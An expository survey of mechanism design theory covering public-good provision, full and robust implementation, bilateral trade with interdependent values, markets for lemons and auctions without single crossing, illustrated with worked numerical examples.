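Suppose 100 residents are considering a bridge that costs 40 per resident. Each resident's value is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, so the average value is 50 and the bridge is worth building more than 99.9% of the time. But one resident's report has almost no effect on whether the bridge is built. If the probability of building is p, a resident with value v can claim a value of 0 and still enjoy the bridge with a probability close to p. To report truthfully, this resident therefore needs a rent of about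 pv. That rent averages 50p, but the bridge creates an average gain of only about 10p per resident.

The bound on rents from the bilateral case makes this precise. After subtracting rents, a resident with value v can contribute 2v − 100 on average, which averages 0 over all residents. The average contribution must be at least 40 across the cases in which they build the bridge. In a large group, the average is almost always close to 0, so they can build only very rarely. The variance of 2v − 100 implies that the probability of building with n residents is at most 2.1/n, or about 2% with 100 residents and 0.2% with 1,000.

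If every resident valued the bridge at 40 or more, an equal charge of 40 would pay for it and nobody would refuse. The difficulty is that the rules must also satisfy residents who value it at nothing. A buyer who understates their value for a good in a double auction risks losing it, but a resident who understates their value for the bridge will probably get it anyway. Compulsory taxes avoid the problem because they allow d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism to work for a group of any size.

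## When is every equilibrium of a mechanism efficient?

Most of the results so far concern only partial implementation, which means that the mechanism has an efficient equilibrium but may also have inefficient ones. In *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Chung and Ely (2019) describe inefficient equilibria that can arise even in a simple second-price auction.

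The two companies have values v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + ½s₁, with signals between 0 and 1. In the efficient equilibrium, each bids 1½ times its signal. In an inefficient equilibrium, each does the same unless its own signal is between 0.4 and 0.6, when company 1 bids 0.6 + ½s₁ and company 2 bids 0.4 + ½s₂. Company 1 then wins whenever both signals are in that range, even if company 2's signal is higher.

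Suppose the signals are 0.45 and 0.55. Company 1 bids 0.825, company 2 bids 0.675, and company 1 pays 0.675 for rights worth 0.725 to it. The rights are worth 0.775 to company 2, but it would have to pay 0.825 to win them. Neither company wants to change its bid, even after learning the other's signal.

With private values, every inefficient equilibrium of this auction involves a bidder using a dominated strategy, such as bidding more than the good could be worth. Here both bids are reasonable. Before company 1 knows s₂, its value for the rights could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

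Full implementation rules out equilibria like this one by requiring every equilibrium to be efficient. This is stricter than requiring only one efficient equilibrium, so the earlier limits still apply. For example, if no mechanism without a subsidy has an equilibrium in which a buyer and seller trade efficiently, then full implementation is also impossible without a subsidy.

### When only the designer is uninformed

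Maskin found the basic condition for full implementation in a paper that he circulated in 1977 and published in 1999. He assumed complete information, meaning that the agents all know the true state of the world and only the designer does not. Let f(θ) be the outcome that the designer wants in state θ. If the designer wants a different outcome in state θ′, Maskin monotonicity requires an agent *i* and an alternative y such that

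- in state θ, *i* likes f(θ) at least as much as y;
- in state θ′, *i* strictly prefers y to f(θ).

Without such an agent, the messages that lead to f(θ) in state θ would also be an equilibrium in state θ′, because nobody would have a new reason to deviate. With three or more agents, the condition is also sufficient if the rule always chooses an outcome that all agents but one rank first.

For example, suppose a tract is worth either 100 or 60 to a company, and the designer wants to sell it at a price of 80 only if it is worth 100. If everyone claims it is worth 100 when it is worth 60, the company can ask to cancel the sale. The request is credible because the company would not make it if the tract were worth 100.

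Now suppose the tract is worth 100 or 90, and the designer wants a price of 80 in the first case and 72 in the second. If everyone claims 90 when the truth is 100, nobody can credibly object. The owner would like a higher price in both states, so an objection from the owner wouldn't show that the value is 100. The company can't show this either, because if it prefers some alternative to buying at 72 when the tract is worth 100, it also prefers that alternative when the tract is worth 90. This rule therefore violates Maskin monotonicity.

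### Rewarding an agent for exposing a joint lie

When agents have private information, honest reporting must first be an equilibrium, so incentive compatibility is necessary. The designer must also be able to break up every joint lie that leads to a wrong outcome. Let α(s) be the list of reports that agents send under such a lie when their true signals are s, and let uᵢ be agent *i*'s utility, including payments. Bayesian monotonicity requires an agent *i* and an alternative rule y, which does not depend on *i*'s own report, such that

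E[uᵢ(f(s), s) | sᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(s₋ᵢ), s) | sᵢ] for every signal sᵢ, and

E[uᵢ(f(α(s)), s) | sᵢ] < E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(s₋ᵢ)), s) | sᵢ] for at least one signal sᵢ.

The first line means that *i* would not ask for the alternative if the others were honest. The second means that some type of *i* would ask for it if the agents were lying according to α. The designer can therefore grant the request without giving *i* a reason to ask for it when the others are honest.

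Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler showed in 1986 that this condition is necessary, and in 1989 Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava found a sufficient condition that nearly matches it. Jackson's *Bayesian Implementation* (1991) gives conditions that are together necessary and sufficient in economic environments with at least three agents. An environment is economic if, whatever the outcome, at least two agents would like to change it. The conditions are incentive compatibility, a slightly stronger form of Bayesian monotonicity, and a technical closure condition that matters only if the designer accepts several rules. For environments that are not economic, the paper gives a sufficient condition that combines monotonicity with a limit on vetoes, and an example in which imposing the two separately is not enough.

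Yan (2025), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, gives an example with a company board and two analysts, each of whom privately sees a signal that demand is high or low. The board wants to invest if both signals are high, leave the market if the senior analyst's is low, and otherwise change nothing. Because the signals are positively correlated, the board can make honesty an equilibrium by paying the analysts only if their reports agree. But the analysts would also be paid if they both said "low" every time.

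A compliance officer with no private information can expose this lie by asking for a bet that pays the officer 6 if both analysts report "low" and costs the officer 4 otherwise. Suppose each analyst's signal is equally likely to be high or low, and the two signals match 70% of the time. If the analysts are honest, both report "low" 35% of the time, and the officer loses 0.5 on average. If they always report "low", the officer gains 6. Asking for the bet therefore reveals the lie, because the officer would expect to lose money on it if the analysts were honest.

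The analysts could instead both report the opposite of what they see. Their reports would then follow exactly the same pattern as honest ones, so no bet on the reports could expose them.

### When agents know more about each other

In Yan's example, giving the chief executive a hint about the analysts' signals solves this remaining problem. The chief executive wants to invest whatever the demand, and leaving the market is her least preferred option. Suppose the hint leads her to believe there is a 40% chance that both signals are high and a 30% chance that both are low. She can propose swapping the decisions that follow reports of "both high" and "both low". The swap makes investment less likely if the analysts are honest and more likely if they always report the opposite, so she proposes it only in the second case.

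Yan also proves that such hints never help with partial implementation. With a hint, honesty must be best in each case the hint might reveal, which is harder to achieve than being best on average across those cases. Yan therefore gives extra information only to agents for whom honesty is a dominant strategy under the desired rule. The results cover only private values and assume that the agents' beliefs after the hint are known.

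### Integer games

The general proofs must cover every possible lie, so they use elaborate mechanisms. Typically, each agent reports a signal, names a whole number, and may object by proposing an alternative rule. If only one agent objects, the designer checks the proposal against the first line of the condition above. If several object, the one who names the highest number gets their favourite outcome. Since whole numbers have no upper limit, everyone wants to name a higher one, so no equilibrium with several objections can exist.

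The integer game is a weak foundation for a practical mechanism because it removes bad equilibria by creating situations in which agents have no best choice, and the theory does not predict what real people would do in them. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, say that many researchers consider such mechanisms impractical, and that work on full implementation has therefore had little influence on applied mechanism design. They blame the assumption that the designer knows exactly what the agents believe about each other, since complicated mechanisms can exploit this knowledge in implausible ways.

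Extra messages can be useful without an integer game. In an example from Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, two agents each have one of two types. Each gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so a joint lie is also an equilibrium. The designer adds a third message, C, with these payoffs:

| An agent's message | The other is honest | The other lies | The other sends C |
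|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is always better than lying, so neither agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, honesty is always better than sending C. Neither agent ends up sending C, but having it available removes the joint lie. Without extra messages or payments, no mechanism can remove the joint lie here. Whitmeyer concludes that replacing every mechanism with a direct one is harmless in general only for a designer who assumes that agents will play the designer's favourite equilibrium.

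### How rounds of reasoning eliminate misreports

Bergemann and Morris ask when a mechanism gives the right outcome whatever the agents believe about each other, provided it is common knowledge that they are rational. For each signal an agent could have, they delete every message that could not be the agent's best choice, then repeat this using only the messages that are left. The mechanism works if all the surviving messages lead to the right outcome. This is equivalent to getting the right outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the agents' beliefs.

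Their main example is a public good. There are I agents with signals between 0 and 1, and each unit of the good is worth

sᵢ + g × (the sum of the others' signals)

to agent *i*. Providing x units costs ½x², so the efficient amount rises with the sum of all signals. A version of the VCG payments makes honesty ex post incentive compatible for any g ≥ 0.

With these payments, agent *i*'s best report is

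rᵢ = sᵢ + g Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sⱼ − rⱼ).

Agent *i* offsets the others' misreports so that the designer calculates *i*'s value correctly. With three agents and g = 0.4, if the other two each understate their signals by 0.1, agent *i* overstates its own by 0.08.

Since signals and reports both lie between 0 and 1, nobody can misreport by more than 1. The most that an agent could ever want to offset is therefore g(I − 1), so larger misreports can be ruled out. But if nobody misreports by more than g(I − 1), nobody needs to offset more than g(I − 1) times that amount. After k rounds, the largest possible misreport is

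[g(I − 1)]ᵏ.

With three agents and g = 0.4, the factor is 0.8. The limit falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 in the first three rounds, to about 0.11 after ten and about 0.01 after twenty. Only honest reports survive every round. With g = 0.6, the factor is 1.2, and the process never rules anything out.

In the second case, some beliefs lead to a bad equilibrium. Suppose an agent with a signal of 0.2 is sure that both others have signals of 0.75, while an agent with a signal of 0.8 is sure that both others have signals of 0.25. Each thinks the good is worth 1.1 per unit. Agents with other signals have similar beliefs, so every type expects this value. If everyone else always reports ½, the agent with the signal of 0.2 thinks the others have understated their signals by a total of 0.5, so it raises its own report by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, from 0.2 to ½. Every other type also reports ½, so the designer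 learns nothing from the reports.

No other mechanism can solve this problem, because under these beliefs all types of an agent want the same things and can expect the same messages from the others. With g = 0.4, such beliefs are impossible, because the good is worth at most 0.8 to an agent with signal 0 and at least 1 to an agent with signal 1.

These beliefs are extreme and could not all come from one shared probability distribution. An agent with a signal of 0.2 is certain the others have 0.75, but an agent with 0.75 is certain the others have about 0.29. The failure at g = 0.6 shows that the designer cannot guarantee the right outcome under every belief, but a bad outcome may still be unlikely.

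### The contraction condition

Robust full implementation therefore requires g to be below 1/(I − 1), while single crossing only requires g to be below 1, however many agents there are. The two limits are the same with two agents, but the limit for robust full implementation falls to ½ with three agents and 0.1 with eleven.

Bergemann and Morris call the general condition the contraction property. As long as some misreports remain possible, at least one agent must have a true signal and a possible misreport that satisfy the following test. If the signal is higher than the misreport, the agent's true value must be higher than the value calculated from everyone's reports, and likewise if it is lower. This must hold whatever signals the other agents have and whichever of their remaining reports they send. The agent then does better by moving its report towards the truth, so the misreport can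 be eliminated.

If values are linear but the weights differ between agents, the matrix of the absolute values of the weights on other agents' signals must have a largest eigenvalue below 1. With two agents, this means the product of the two absolute values must be below 1. If only one agent's information matters to the others, the eigenvalue is 0 and the condition always holds. Because the matrix uses absolute values, negative dependence makes the condition as hard to meet as positive dependence of the same size, although it made budgets easier to balance in earlier sections.

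The condition fails when g = 1, even though the agents then agree completely about what the designer should do. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but each agent fully offsets any mistake it expects from the others, so mistakes never shrink. With private values, g = 0 and agents have no reason to offset each other's mistakes, so honesty being strictly better than every lie is enough for full implementation.

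In the environments that Bergemann and Morris study, a mechanism can implement a rule that responds to every agent's signal in every equilibrium, whatever the agents believe, if and only if the contraction property and a strict form of ex post incentive compatibility hold. When both hold, it is enough to ask agents for their signals. When either fails, extra messages do not help, at least in mechanisms without the unlimited choices of an integer game. A designer could instead require only that every ex post equilibrium produce the right outcome. This is much easier to achieve, but it allows bad equilibria that depend on particular beliefs, like the one in which everyone reports ½.

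Whether g is small enough depends on why values are interdependent. Bergemann and Morris consider agents who each see one signal that combines a common part of the value, a private part and an error. If all three have equal variance, g is 0.2 with two agents and 1/(I + 3) with I agents, so the condition g(I − 1) < 1 always holds. Each rival's signal matters less as the group grows, because the others already reveal much of the common part. But if the error's variance is four times that of each other part, the condition fails with five or more agents.

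### Unique outcomes in auctions

Chung and Ely, who first circulated their paper in 2000, found the same limit for the generalized Vickrey auction. They repeatedly eliminate weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. With two bidders, single crossing ensures that only the efficient outcome survives. This process eventually eliminates the bad equilibrium from the start of this section, and all others like it, though it takes more rounds when the companies misbid over a narrower range.

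When three or more bidders have values of the same linear form as in the public-good example, the auction has a unique efficient outcome only if g is below 1/(I − 1), where I is the number of bidders. With three bidders and g = 0.6, single crossing holds, so the auction has an honest and efficient equilibrium. But every report between 0.09 and 0.64 survives elimination for a bidder with a signal of 0.2, and every report between 0.36 and 0.91 survives for a bidder with a signal of 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, the bidder with the lower signal could win.

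Chung and Ely leave open whether an auction with extra messages could do better. The revelation principle fails for repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and in their example an otherwise impossible rule works once each agent has a third message. Bergemann and Morris answer this question for outcomes that must be right under all beliefs. Their method requires honesty to be strictly best, but a small misreport in a Vickrey auction often changes nothing, so they use a slightly inefficient rule that sometimes ignores who has the highest value and gives each bidder a chance of winning in proportion to its own report. This rule works if g is below 1/(I − 1). Otherwise, no mechanism can implement it robustly, however complicated.

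Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome can make full implementation much easier when the designer knows the agents' beliefs. Accepting this chance helps far less when the mechanism must work under all beliefs, because the contraction property is still necessary.

### Using partial knowledge of beliefs

Designers often have partial knowledge of what agents believe. In 2017, Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta showed how designers can use this knowledge to set payments that remove bad equilibria, including when values are interdependent.

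In the public-good example with three agents and g = 0.6, suppose the designer knows only that every agent, whatever its own signal, expects each of the others' signals to average ½. The designer can then add a payment to agent *i* in proportion to

rᵢ(rⱼ + rₖ − 1),

where j and k are the other two agents. If they are honest, agent *i* expects this payment to be zero whatever it reports. But at the right scale, it exactly cancels agent *i*'s reason to offset the others' misreports. The best report becomes

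rᵢ = sᵢ + 0.6 × (E[sⱼ + sₖ] − 1) = sᵢ,

whatever the others report. The equilibrium in which everyone reports ½ disappears, and the same method works for any g.

The designer does not need to know the rest of the distribution, or whether the agents' beliefs are correct. But if the designer is wrong about the average the agents expect, the agents misreport their signals. For example, if they expect the others' signals to average 0.6, each exaggerates its own signal by 0.12. Ollár and Penta's method also requires values and payments to vary smoothly with signals and reports.

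### Payments that leave only the honest equilibrium

In November 2026, Whitmeyer proved a stronger result for private values, independent signals and a finite number of types. If honesty is strictly best for every agent when the others are honest, the designer can change the payments so that honesty is the only equilibrium. The decision rule stays the same, and so does each agent's expected payment for any report when the others are honest.

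The method uses bets on whether agents report each type as often as they should. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to have a high or a low value. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a fixed sum if their reports match, and agent 1 pays agent 2 the same sum if they differ. If one agent is honest, the reports match half the time whatever the other does, so the bet does not affect the other's incentives. If agent 1 reports "high" more than half the time, agent 2 gains by always reporting "low". Agent 1 then wants to report "low" too, after which agent 2 prefers "high". With high enough stakes, both agents report "high" about half the time in any equilibrium.

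If both agents report the opposite of their true values, each faces the same mix of reports as if the other were honest. With independent private values, nothing else about the other agent matters, so each strictly prefers honesty and the joint lie is not an equilibrium. This last step fails when values are interdependent. If agent 2 always reports the opposite, a report of "high" means that its signal is low, which changes what the outcome is worth to agent 1.

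For a buyer and a seller with finitely many possible values, the result means that a designer can get arbitrarily close to the second best without risking a no-trade equilibrium. However, the stakes may have to be very large. They also have to be larger for some agents than for others, so the budget balances only on average and an outsider must cover the differences.

### When the number of agents of each type is known

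*Market tallies* (Vaccari 2026) studies markets in which buyers' values depend on quality that only the sellers know. Before anyone reports, a registry or another independent source publishes a certified statistic about the number of traders of each type. The mechanism calculates the same statistic from the reports and cancels all trade if the two don't match. Otherwise it carries out the trades that would be efficient if the reports were true, each at a price halfway between the reported value and the reported cost.

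With two qualities and two types of buyer, the statistic only has to show whether the number of high-quality sellers plus the number of high-value buyers is odd or even. If one person lies, the reported total no longer matches the statistic, and the mechanism cancels trade. Honest reporting is therefore an ex post equilibrium, in which trade is efficient, nobody loses and the budget balances. The earlier impossibility results do not apply because the mechanism uses information from outside the reports.

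But the check cannot detect two lies that cancel out. One of Vaccari's examples has one good of each quality, one buyer of each type, and sellers who place no value on their goods.

| | High-quality good | Low-quality good |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the high-value buyer | 10 | 5 |
| Value to the low-value buyer | 6 | 4 |

Efficient trade creates 10 + 4 = 14. If each buyer claims to be the other type, the counts are still correct, but trade creates only 6 + 5 = 11. The high-value buyer gets the low-quality good for 2 and gains 3, while the low-value buyer gets the high-quality good for 5 and gains 1. If both were honest, they would gain 5 and 2 respectively. But if only one of them switches to the truth, the counts no longer match and neither gets anything, so the same threat that supports the honest equilibrium also supports this one.

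There can also be equilibria with no trade. If the exact counts are public and the agents' reports contain two errors that do not cancel out, no single agent can make the counts match, so none has a reason to change their report. Certifying each trader's type individually would remove these equilibria, and so would audits with large enough penalties. But Vaccari points out that if audits make honesty a dominant strategy, traders are honest mainly because of the audits, and the published counts add little.

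## How much can be secured when values are interdependent?

Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, for one buyer and one seller with independent private values, the second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains from trade. No such general guarantee holds with interdependent values, because the market for used cars can collapse completely even if every sale would create value. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a fixed share of either the gains from trade or total welfare, which includes the value of an object that stays with its seller. Some of these guarantees hold in one equilibrium of the best mechanism, and others hold in every equilibrium of a simple mechanism.

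### How well each side knows its own value

In *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues study how much welfare the best mechanism can secure when participation is voluntary and the budget balances. The buyer's and seller's signals are independent, and each trader's value is the sum of a part that depends on the buyer's signal and a part that depends on the seller's. Let α be the share of the seller's average value that comes from the seller's own signal, and let β be the same share for the buyer. A trader with a share of 1 knows its own value, and one with a share of 0 learns nothing about its value from its own signal. With private values, α = β = 1, and in Akerlof's used-car market, α = 1 and β = 0.

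Every pair (α, β) is a point in a square. On the edges of the square, at least one trader knows either everything or nothing about its own value. The table shows the share of first-best welfare that the best mechanism can guarantee on these edges. "None" means that for any share, however small, there are valuation functions under which even the best mechanism achieves less than that share.

| Edge of the square | Guaranteed share of first-best welfare |
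|---|---|
| Seller knows its value (α = 1), β above 0 | at least β/4, at most 1.5β |
| Seller knows nothing about its value (α = 0), β below 1 | at least (1 − β)/(2 − β); at most of order √(1 − β) when β is near 1 |
| Buyer knows its value (β = 1), α below 1 | none |
| Buyer knows nothing about its value (β = 0), α above 0 | none |

### What acceptance reveals

The guarantees fail because a trader learns something from the other's willingness to trade. Suppose only the buyer has a signal, x, so that α = 0 and β = 1. The signal equals each whole number x from 1 to 200 with probability 10⁻ˣ, and the object is then worth 10ˣ to the buyer and a tenth of that to the seller. Otherwise the object is worth nothing to either. Each of the 200 signals adds 10⁻ˣ × 10ˣ = 1 to the buyer's average value, which is therefore 200, while the seller's is 20.

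At a price of 1,000, the buyer accepts if x is 3 or more. But in those cases the object is worth 17,820 to the seller on average, so the seller refuses. The seller refuses every price below about 10¹⁹⁰, and at prices that high, trade is so rare that it adds little welfare. The general bound in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* implies that no mechanism, however complicated, can achieve more than 20% of first-best welfare here, and the seller achieves half of that by keeping the object. The achievable share falls towards zero as the numbers become more extreme.

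Single crossing holds in this example, so the obstacle is the budget. An outsider could pay the seller 20 and let the buyer have the object for free, which would create a gain of 180. It would also help if neither trader saw x, because both would then accept any price between 20 and 200.

The positive results cover cases where this inference does no harm. A seller with α = 1 already knows what the object is worth to it, so it learns nothing useful from the buyer's acceptance. The designer can take a mechanism for private values and let the buyer choose among the offers the seller could receive under it. The part of the buyer's value that depends on the seller's signal only makes the buyer willing to offer more. If single crossing also holds, the guarantee is at least 18% for every β. As the example showed, single crossing makes no such difference when the buyer, rather than the seller, knows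 its own value.

If α = 0, the designer can set a price that the buyer always accepts, so acceptance reveals no information. This price is the average of the part of the buyer's value that depends on the seller's signal. If the seller's average value is no higher than this price, they always trade. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

These guarantees are fragile. When β = 0.01, the best mechanism always keeps almost half of first-best welfare if α = 0, but some valuation functions limit it to 2% if α is even slightly above 0. This happens because α and β are averages, so a signal that contributes little to a trader's value on average can still matter enormously in rare cases, as in the example. Most points inside the square are expected to allow no constant guarantee, but this has been proved only for some regions.

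These mechanisms are only Bayesian incentive compatible, and imposing ex post constraints can eliminate trade. Suppose an object of quality q, uniform between 0 and 1, is worth 3q to the buyer and q + 0.01 to the seller, who alone knows q. At a fixed price of 1.01, the seller always accepts, and so does the buyer, who gets an object worth 1.5 on average. But if neither trader may ever regret the outcome, they cannot trade when q = 0, because the object is then worth 0 to the buyer and 0.01 to the seller. The seller will report q honestly only if a lower q leads to a sale at least as often as a higher one, so they cannot trade at any higher q either.

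### Linear and polynomial values

The extreme examples use values that rise very steeply with the signal. If both signals are uniform between 0 and 1 and values are linear in them with nonnegative weights, a simple rule always secures at least 20% of first-best welfare. If the buyer's average value is at most four times the seller's, the seller keeps the object. Otherwise, the designer posts a price of half the buyer's average value. A linear value is never more than twice its average, so the seller's value cannot exceed this price, and the seller always accepts. The buyer accepts whenever its own signal is above ½, and may also accept at lower signals.

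This guarantee does not cover the gains from trade. In another example from *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, the object is worth b + 2s to the buyer and s + 2b to the seller, where b and s are their signals. No fixed price leads to trade. The buyer accepts when b is above some cutoff, so the buyer's acceptance raises the seller's estimate of what the object is worth to it. The seller accepts when s is below some cutoff, so the seller's acceptance lowers the buyer's estimate. Once both account for this, the lowest price a seller at the cutoff will accept is at least 1 above the highest price a buyer at the cutoff will pay.

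In this example, never trading keeps 90% of first-best welfare (1.5 out of 1.67) but none of the gains from trade. No other mechanism does better. The gain from trade is s − b, so the traders should trade when s is high and b is low. But for them to report s and b honestly, the buyer must buy at least as often when b rises, and the seller must sell at least as often when s falls. A mechanism can therefore secure a constant share of welfare without securing any gains from trade.

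For polynomials of degree k, the guaranteed share of welfare is at least 1/(1 + (k + 1)²) and at most 1/k. With k = 10, it is between 0.8% and 10%. The upper limit comes from a version of the lemons problem in which the seller knows x, uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is worth xᵏ to the seller and kxᵏ to the buyer. The seller would accept a price of 1 whatever the value of x, but the buyer would refuse it because the object is worth only k/(k + 1) to the buyer on average. No other price or mechanism leads to trade either, so the seller keeps the object even though it is always worth k times as much to the buyer.

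The impossibility results for welfare also apply to gains from trade, but the positive results do not. Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues left open the question of when a mechanism can guarantee a share of these gains.

### Every equilibrium of a simple offer

*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) gives a partial answer for simple games instead of specially designed mechanisms. In the main version, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Durvasula and Roughgarden look for the share of the first-best gains that is achieved in every sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every price, including prices the seller was not expected to name. Without such a requirement, there is always an equilibrium with no trade.

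In the first example, an object's quality q is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Each trader has a private taste for quality, a, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and values the object at a times q. The buyer should get the object whenever its taste is stronger than the seller's, so the first-best gains are 1.5 × 1/6 = 1/4. If the buyer also knew q, the seller would still set too high a price, as a monopolist does, and the gains would be 3/16.

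When the buyer does not know q, the price becomes a signal of quality. A seller who values the object at more than 1 must have one of quality 2 and would like to show this with a high price. But a seller who values an object of quality 1 at almost 1 would then ask the same price. If the buyer took a price of 1.5 as proof of quality 2, a seller with a value of 1 would earn 1/8 on average by asking 1.5, but only 1/48 by asking 7/6, the best price when the buyer cannot rule out quality 1.

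In equilibrium, the high price must be unattractive to imitators. All sellers with values between 1 and 1.91 therefore ask about 1.96, which only 2% of buyers accept. Most of these sellers would prefer to charge less, but a lower price would no longer convince buyers. The gains in this equilibrium are 1/6, two-thirds of the first best. Other equilibria are more complicated, and in the worst of them the gains fall to 1/8, half of the first best.

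### Rare bad news

Small changes to the example remove any fixed guarantee. Suppose tastes are uniformly distributed between ½ and 1, and quality q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller now learns only whether q is below a threshold t ≤ ½. The first-best gains are 1/24.

In one equilibrium, buyers take any offer as a sign that q is below t. If t = 0.1, they expect a quality of 0.05 and pay at most 0.05. Sellers with good news value the object at 0.275 or more, so they don't sell, and the buyers' belief is correct. Trade happens only after bad news, at a monopoly price, and achieves ¾t² of the gains, or 0.75% when t = 0.1.

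The bad news is rare, but it determines how buyers respond to every offer. This is not the only equilibrium, and in others the traders keep a share that does not shrink with t.

### A comparison with private values

Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that, under some conditions on the distributions, rare bad news is the only obstacle to a constant share when the buyer is uninformed. Their proof does not require working out the equilibria. Let π be the probability that the seller receives the worst possible signal, and let d be the average quality given that signal. Whatever a buyer infers from the price, it expects a quality of at least d, so a buyer with taste a accepts any price below d × a.

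The seller can thus earn at least as much as in an imaginary market where everyone knows that quality is d and values are private. If tastes have a log-concave density, as uniform, normal and exponential distributions do, a seller in that market earns at least 1/e, or 37%, of its first-best gains. Sellers with better signals can always refuse to sell, and buyers can refuse to buy, so neither group loses on average. In any equilibrium, the share of the first-best gains is therefore at least

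(π/e) × d/(average quality).

In the first example, π = ½, d = 1 and the average quality is 1.5, so the bound is 12%, well below the true worst case of 50%. In the second example, the bound is 0.37t², about half the share in the equilibrium described above.

The guarantee can be made to depend only on π if quality is also assumed to be no more spread out than an exponential distribution with the same mean. A signal with probability π then cannot imply too low a quality, and the guaranteed share is at least π²/(4e), or about 0.09π². The second example shows that the dependence on π² is unavoidable. The worst signal tends to be rarer when sellers can distinguish quality more finely, so the guarantee tends to be weaker in markets with better-informed sellers.

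If the buyer is informed too, the seller must consider what acceptance implies about quality. Suppose quality is 1 or 3 with equal probability, only the buyer knows which, and the buyer's taste is uniform between 1 and 2. A seller with a taste of 1 values the object at 2 on average. If quality were known to be 2, a price of 3 would earn this seller a profit of 1 half the time. But when only the buyer knows the quality, a buyer pays 3 only if quality is 3, and the seller makes no profit because the object is also worth 3 to the seller. The best price is 4.5, which earns an average profit of 3/8.

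The proof handles this by setting d to the average quality when the seller has its worst signal and the buyer has its best. The guarantee becomes π²π⁺/(4e). Here π⁺ is the smallest probability of the buyer's best signal given any signal of the seller, and π is now the smallest probability of the seller's worst signal given any signal of the buyer. The same bound holds when the buyer makes the offer. A similar bound holds under weaker assumptions about tastes when a coin toss decides who makes the offer.

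These results also cover values of the form cx + y, where c is the common quality and x and y are private. The share can again vanish if x and y almost offset each other. For example, suppose each trader's value is close to 1 + (c − 1)x, and c averages 1. The trader with the higher x should have the object if c is above 1, and the other trader should have it if c is below 1. If neither trader knows anything about c, they see almost no reason to trade. Most of this loss comes from the benchmark, because Durvasula and Roughgarden measure the first best using the true c, which includes gains that no mechanism could recover when nobody knows c.

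### Auctions without single crossing

In auctions, the good is often worth nothing to the seller, so welfare equals the gains from trade. The budget need not balance, so when each bidder's signal is a single number, the remaining obstacle to efficiency is a failure of single crossing. Each guarantee below is the share of first-best welfare that a well-chosen mechanism achieves, at least, in its truthful ex post equilibrium. The same mechanism may also have equilibria with lower welfare.

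*Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, only bidder A has a signal. The good is worth 1 to A and 0 to B if the signal is low, and 2 to A and 1,000 to B if it is high. A will report its signal honestly only if it wins at least as often when the signal is high as when it is low. An auction without lotteries must therefore give the good to B when it is worthless to B, or to A when B values it 500 times as much. Choosing the winner by coin toss achieves at least half of first-best welfare whether the signal is low or high. No other rule guarantees noticeably more, because if A wins with probability x after a low signal, B wins with probability at most 1 − x after a high one.

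In the second example, ten bidders each have a high or low signal, and the good is worth 1 to a bidder if all nine others have high signals, and almost nothing otherwise. When all ten signals are high, some bidder wins at most 10% of the time. If that bidder's signal were low instead, only that bidder would value the good at 1, but its chance of winning could not be higher. Therefore, no rule can guarantee more than about 10% of the highest possible value, and a random draw achieves this.

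In earlier work from 2018, two of these authors, with Amos Fiat and Kira Goldner, measured how badly single crossing fails. Values satisfy c-single crossing if a bidder's signal raises any rival's value by at most c times as much as it raises the bidder's own value. No mechanism can guarantee more than 1/c of first-best welfare for all such values. With two bidders, an auction without lotteries achieves 1/c, but with n bidders the known guarantees are only 1/((n − 1)c) without lotteries and 1/(2c^(3/2)√n) with them.

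In Dasgupta and Maskin's oil example, where a field of s units is worth 2s − 1 to company 1 and 3s − 2 to company 2, c is 1.5. Always giving the field to company 1 keeps at least two-thirds of first-best welfare on any field worth drilling.

### Diminishing returns to information

The outcome in the ten-bidder example is so bad because the signals are valuable only in combination. Eden and colleagues rule this out with a condition called submodularity over signals (SOS). It requires that a given increase in one bidder's signal raise any bidder's value by no more when the other signals are high than when they are low. Values that are sums of signals satisfy this condition, as do values that rise more and more slowly as the sum grows, but products of signals do not.

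Under SOS, a simple lottery guarantees a quarter of first-best welfare for any number of bidders. The seller tosses a coin for each bidder to decide whether it is a candidate or is excluded from winning. The seller then estimates each candidate's value from that candidate's own signal and the excluded bidders' signals, setting the other candidates' signals to their lowest level. The candidate with the highest estimate wins. A candidate's report affects only its own estimate, so a higher signal can only help it win, and suitable payments make honest reporting optimal. Excluded bidders gain nothing by lying because they cannot win whatever they report.

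The bidder with the highest value is a candidate half of the time. When it is, its estimate averages at least half of its true value. To see why, suppose the good is worth 100 to this bidder, and split the other bidders into any two groups. If the first group's signals alone give an estimate of 30, adding the second group's signals raises it by 70. By diminishing returns, the second group's signals alone would raise the estimate by at least 70, so the two groups' estimates add up to at least 100. Each group is equally likely to be the losers, so the average is at least 50.

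*Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (Lu, Sun and Zhou, 2022) raised the guarantee from 25% to 30.2%, the best known for a single good. The lottery does better when the second-highest value is close to the highest, because the good often goes to a strong bidder even if the strongest one is a certain loser. The paper combines it with a second rule that does better when one bidder is far ahead. Under the second rule, each bidder's chance of winning is half the percentage by which the highest value would fall without that bidder and its information. If removing a bidder would cut the highest value from 100 to 40, that bidder wins with probability 30%. SOS ensures that these chances never add up to more than 100%. Using the second rule 21% of the time and the lottery otherwise gives the same guarantee however close the two highest values are.

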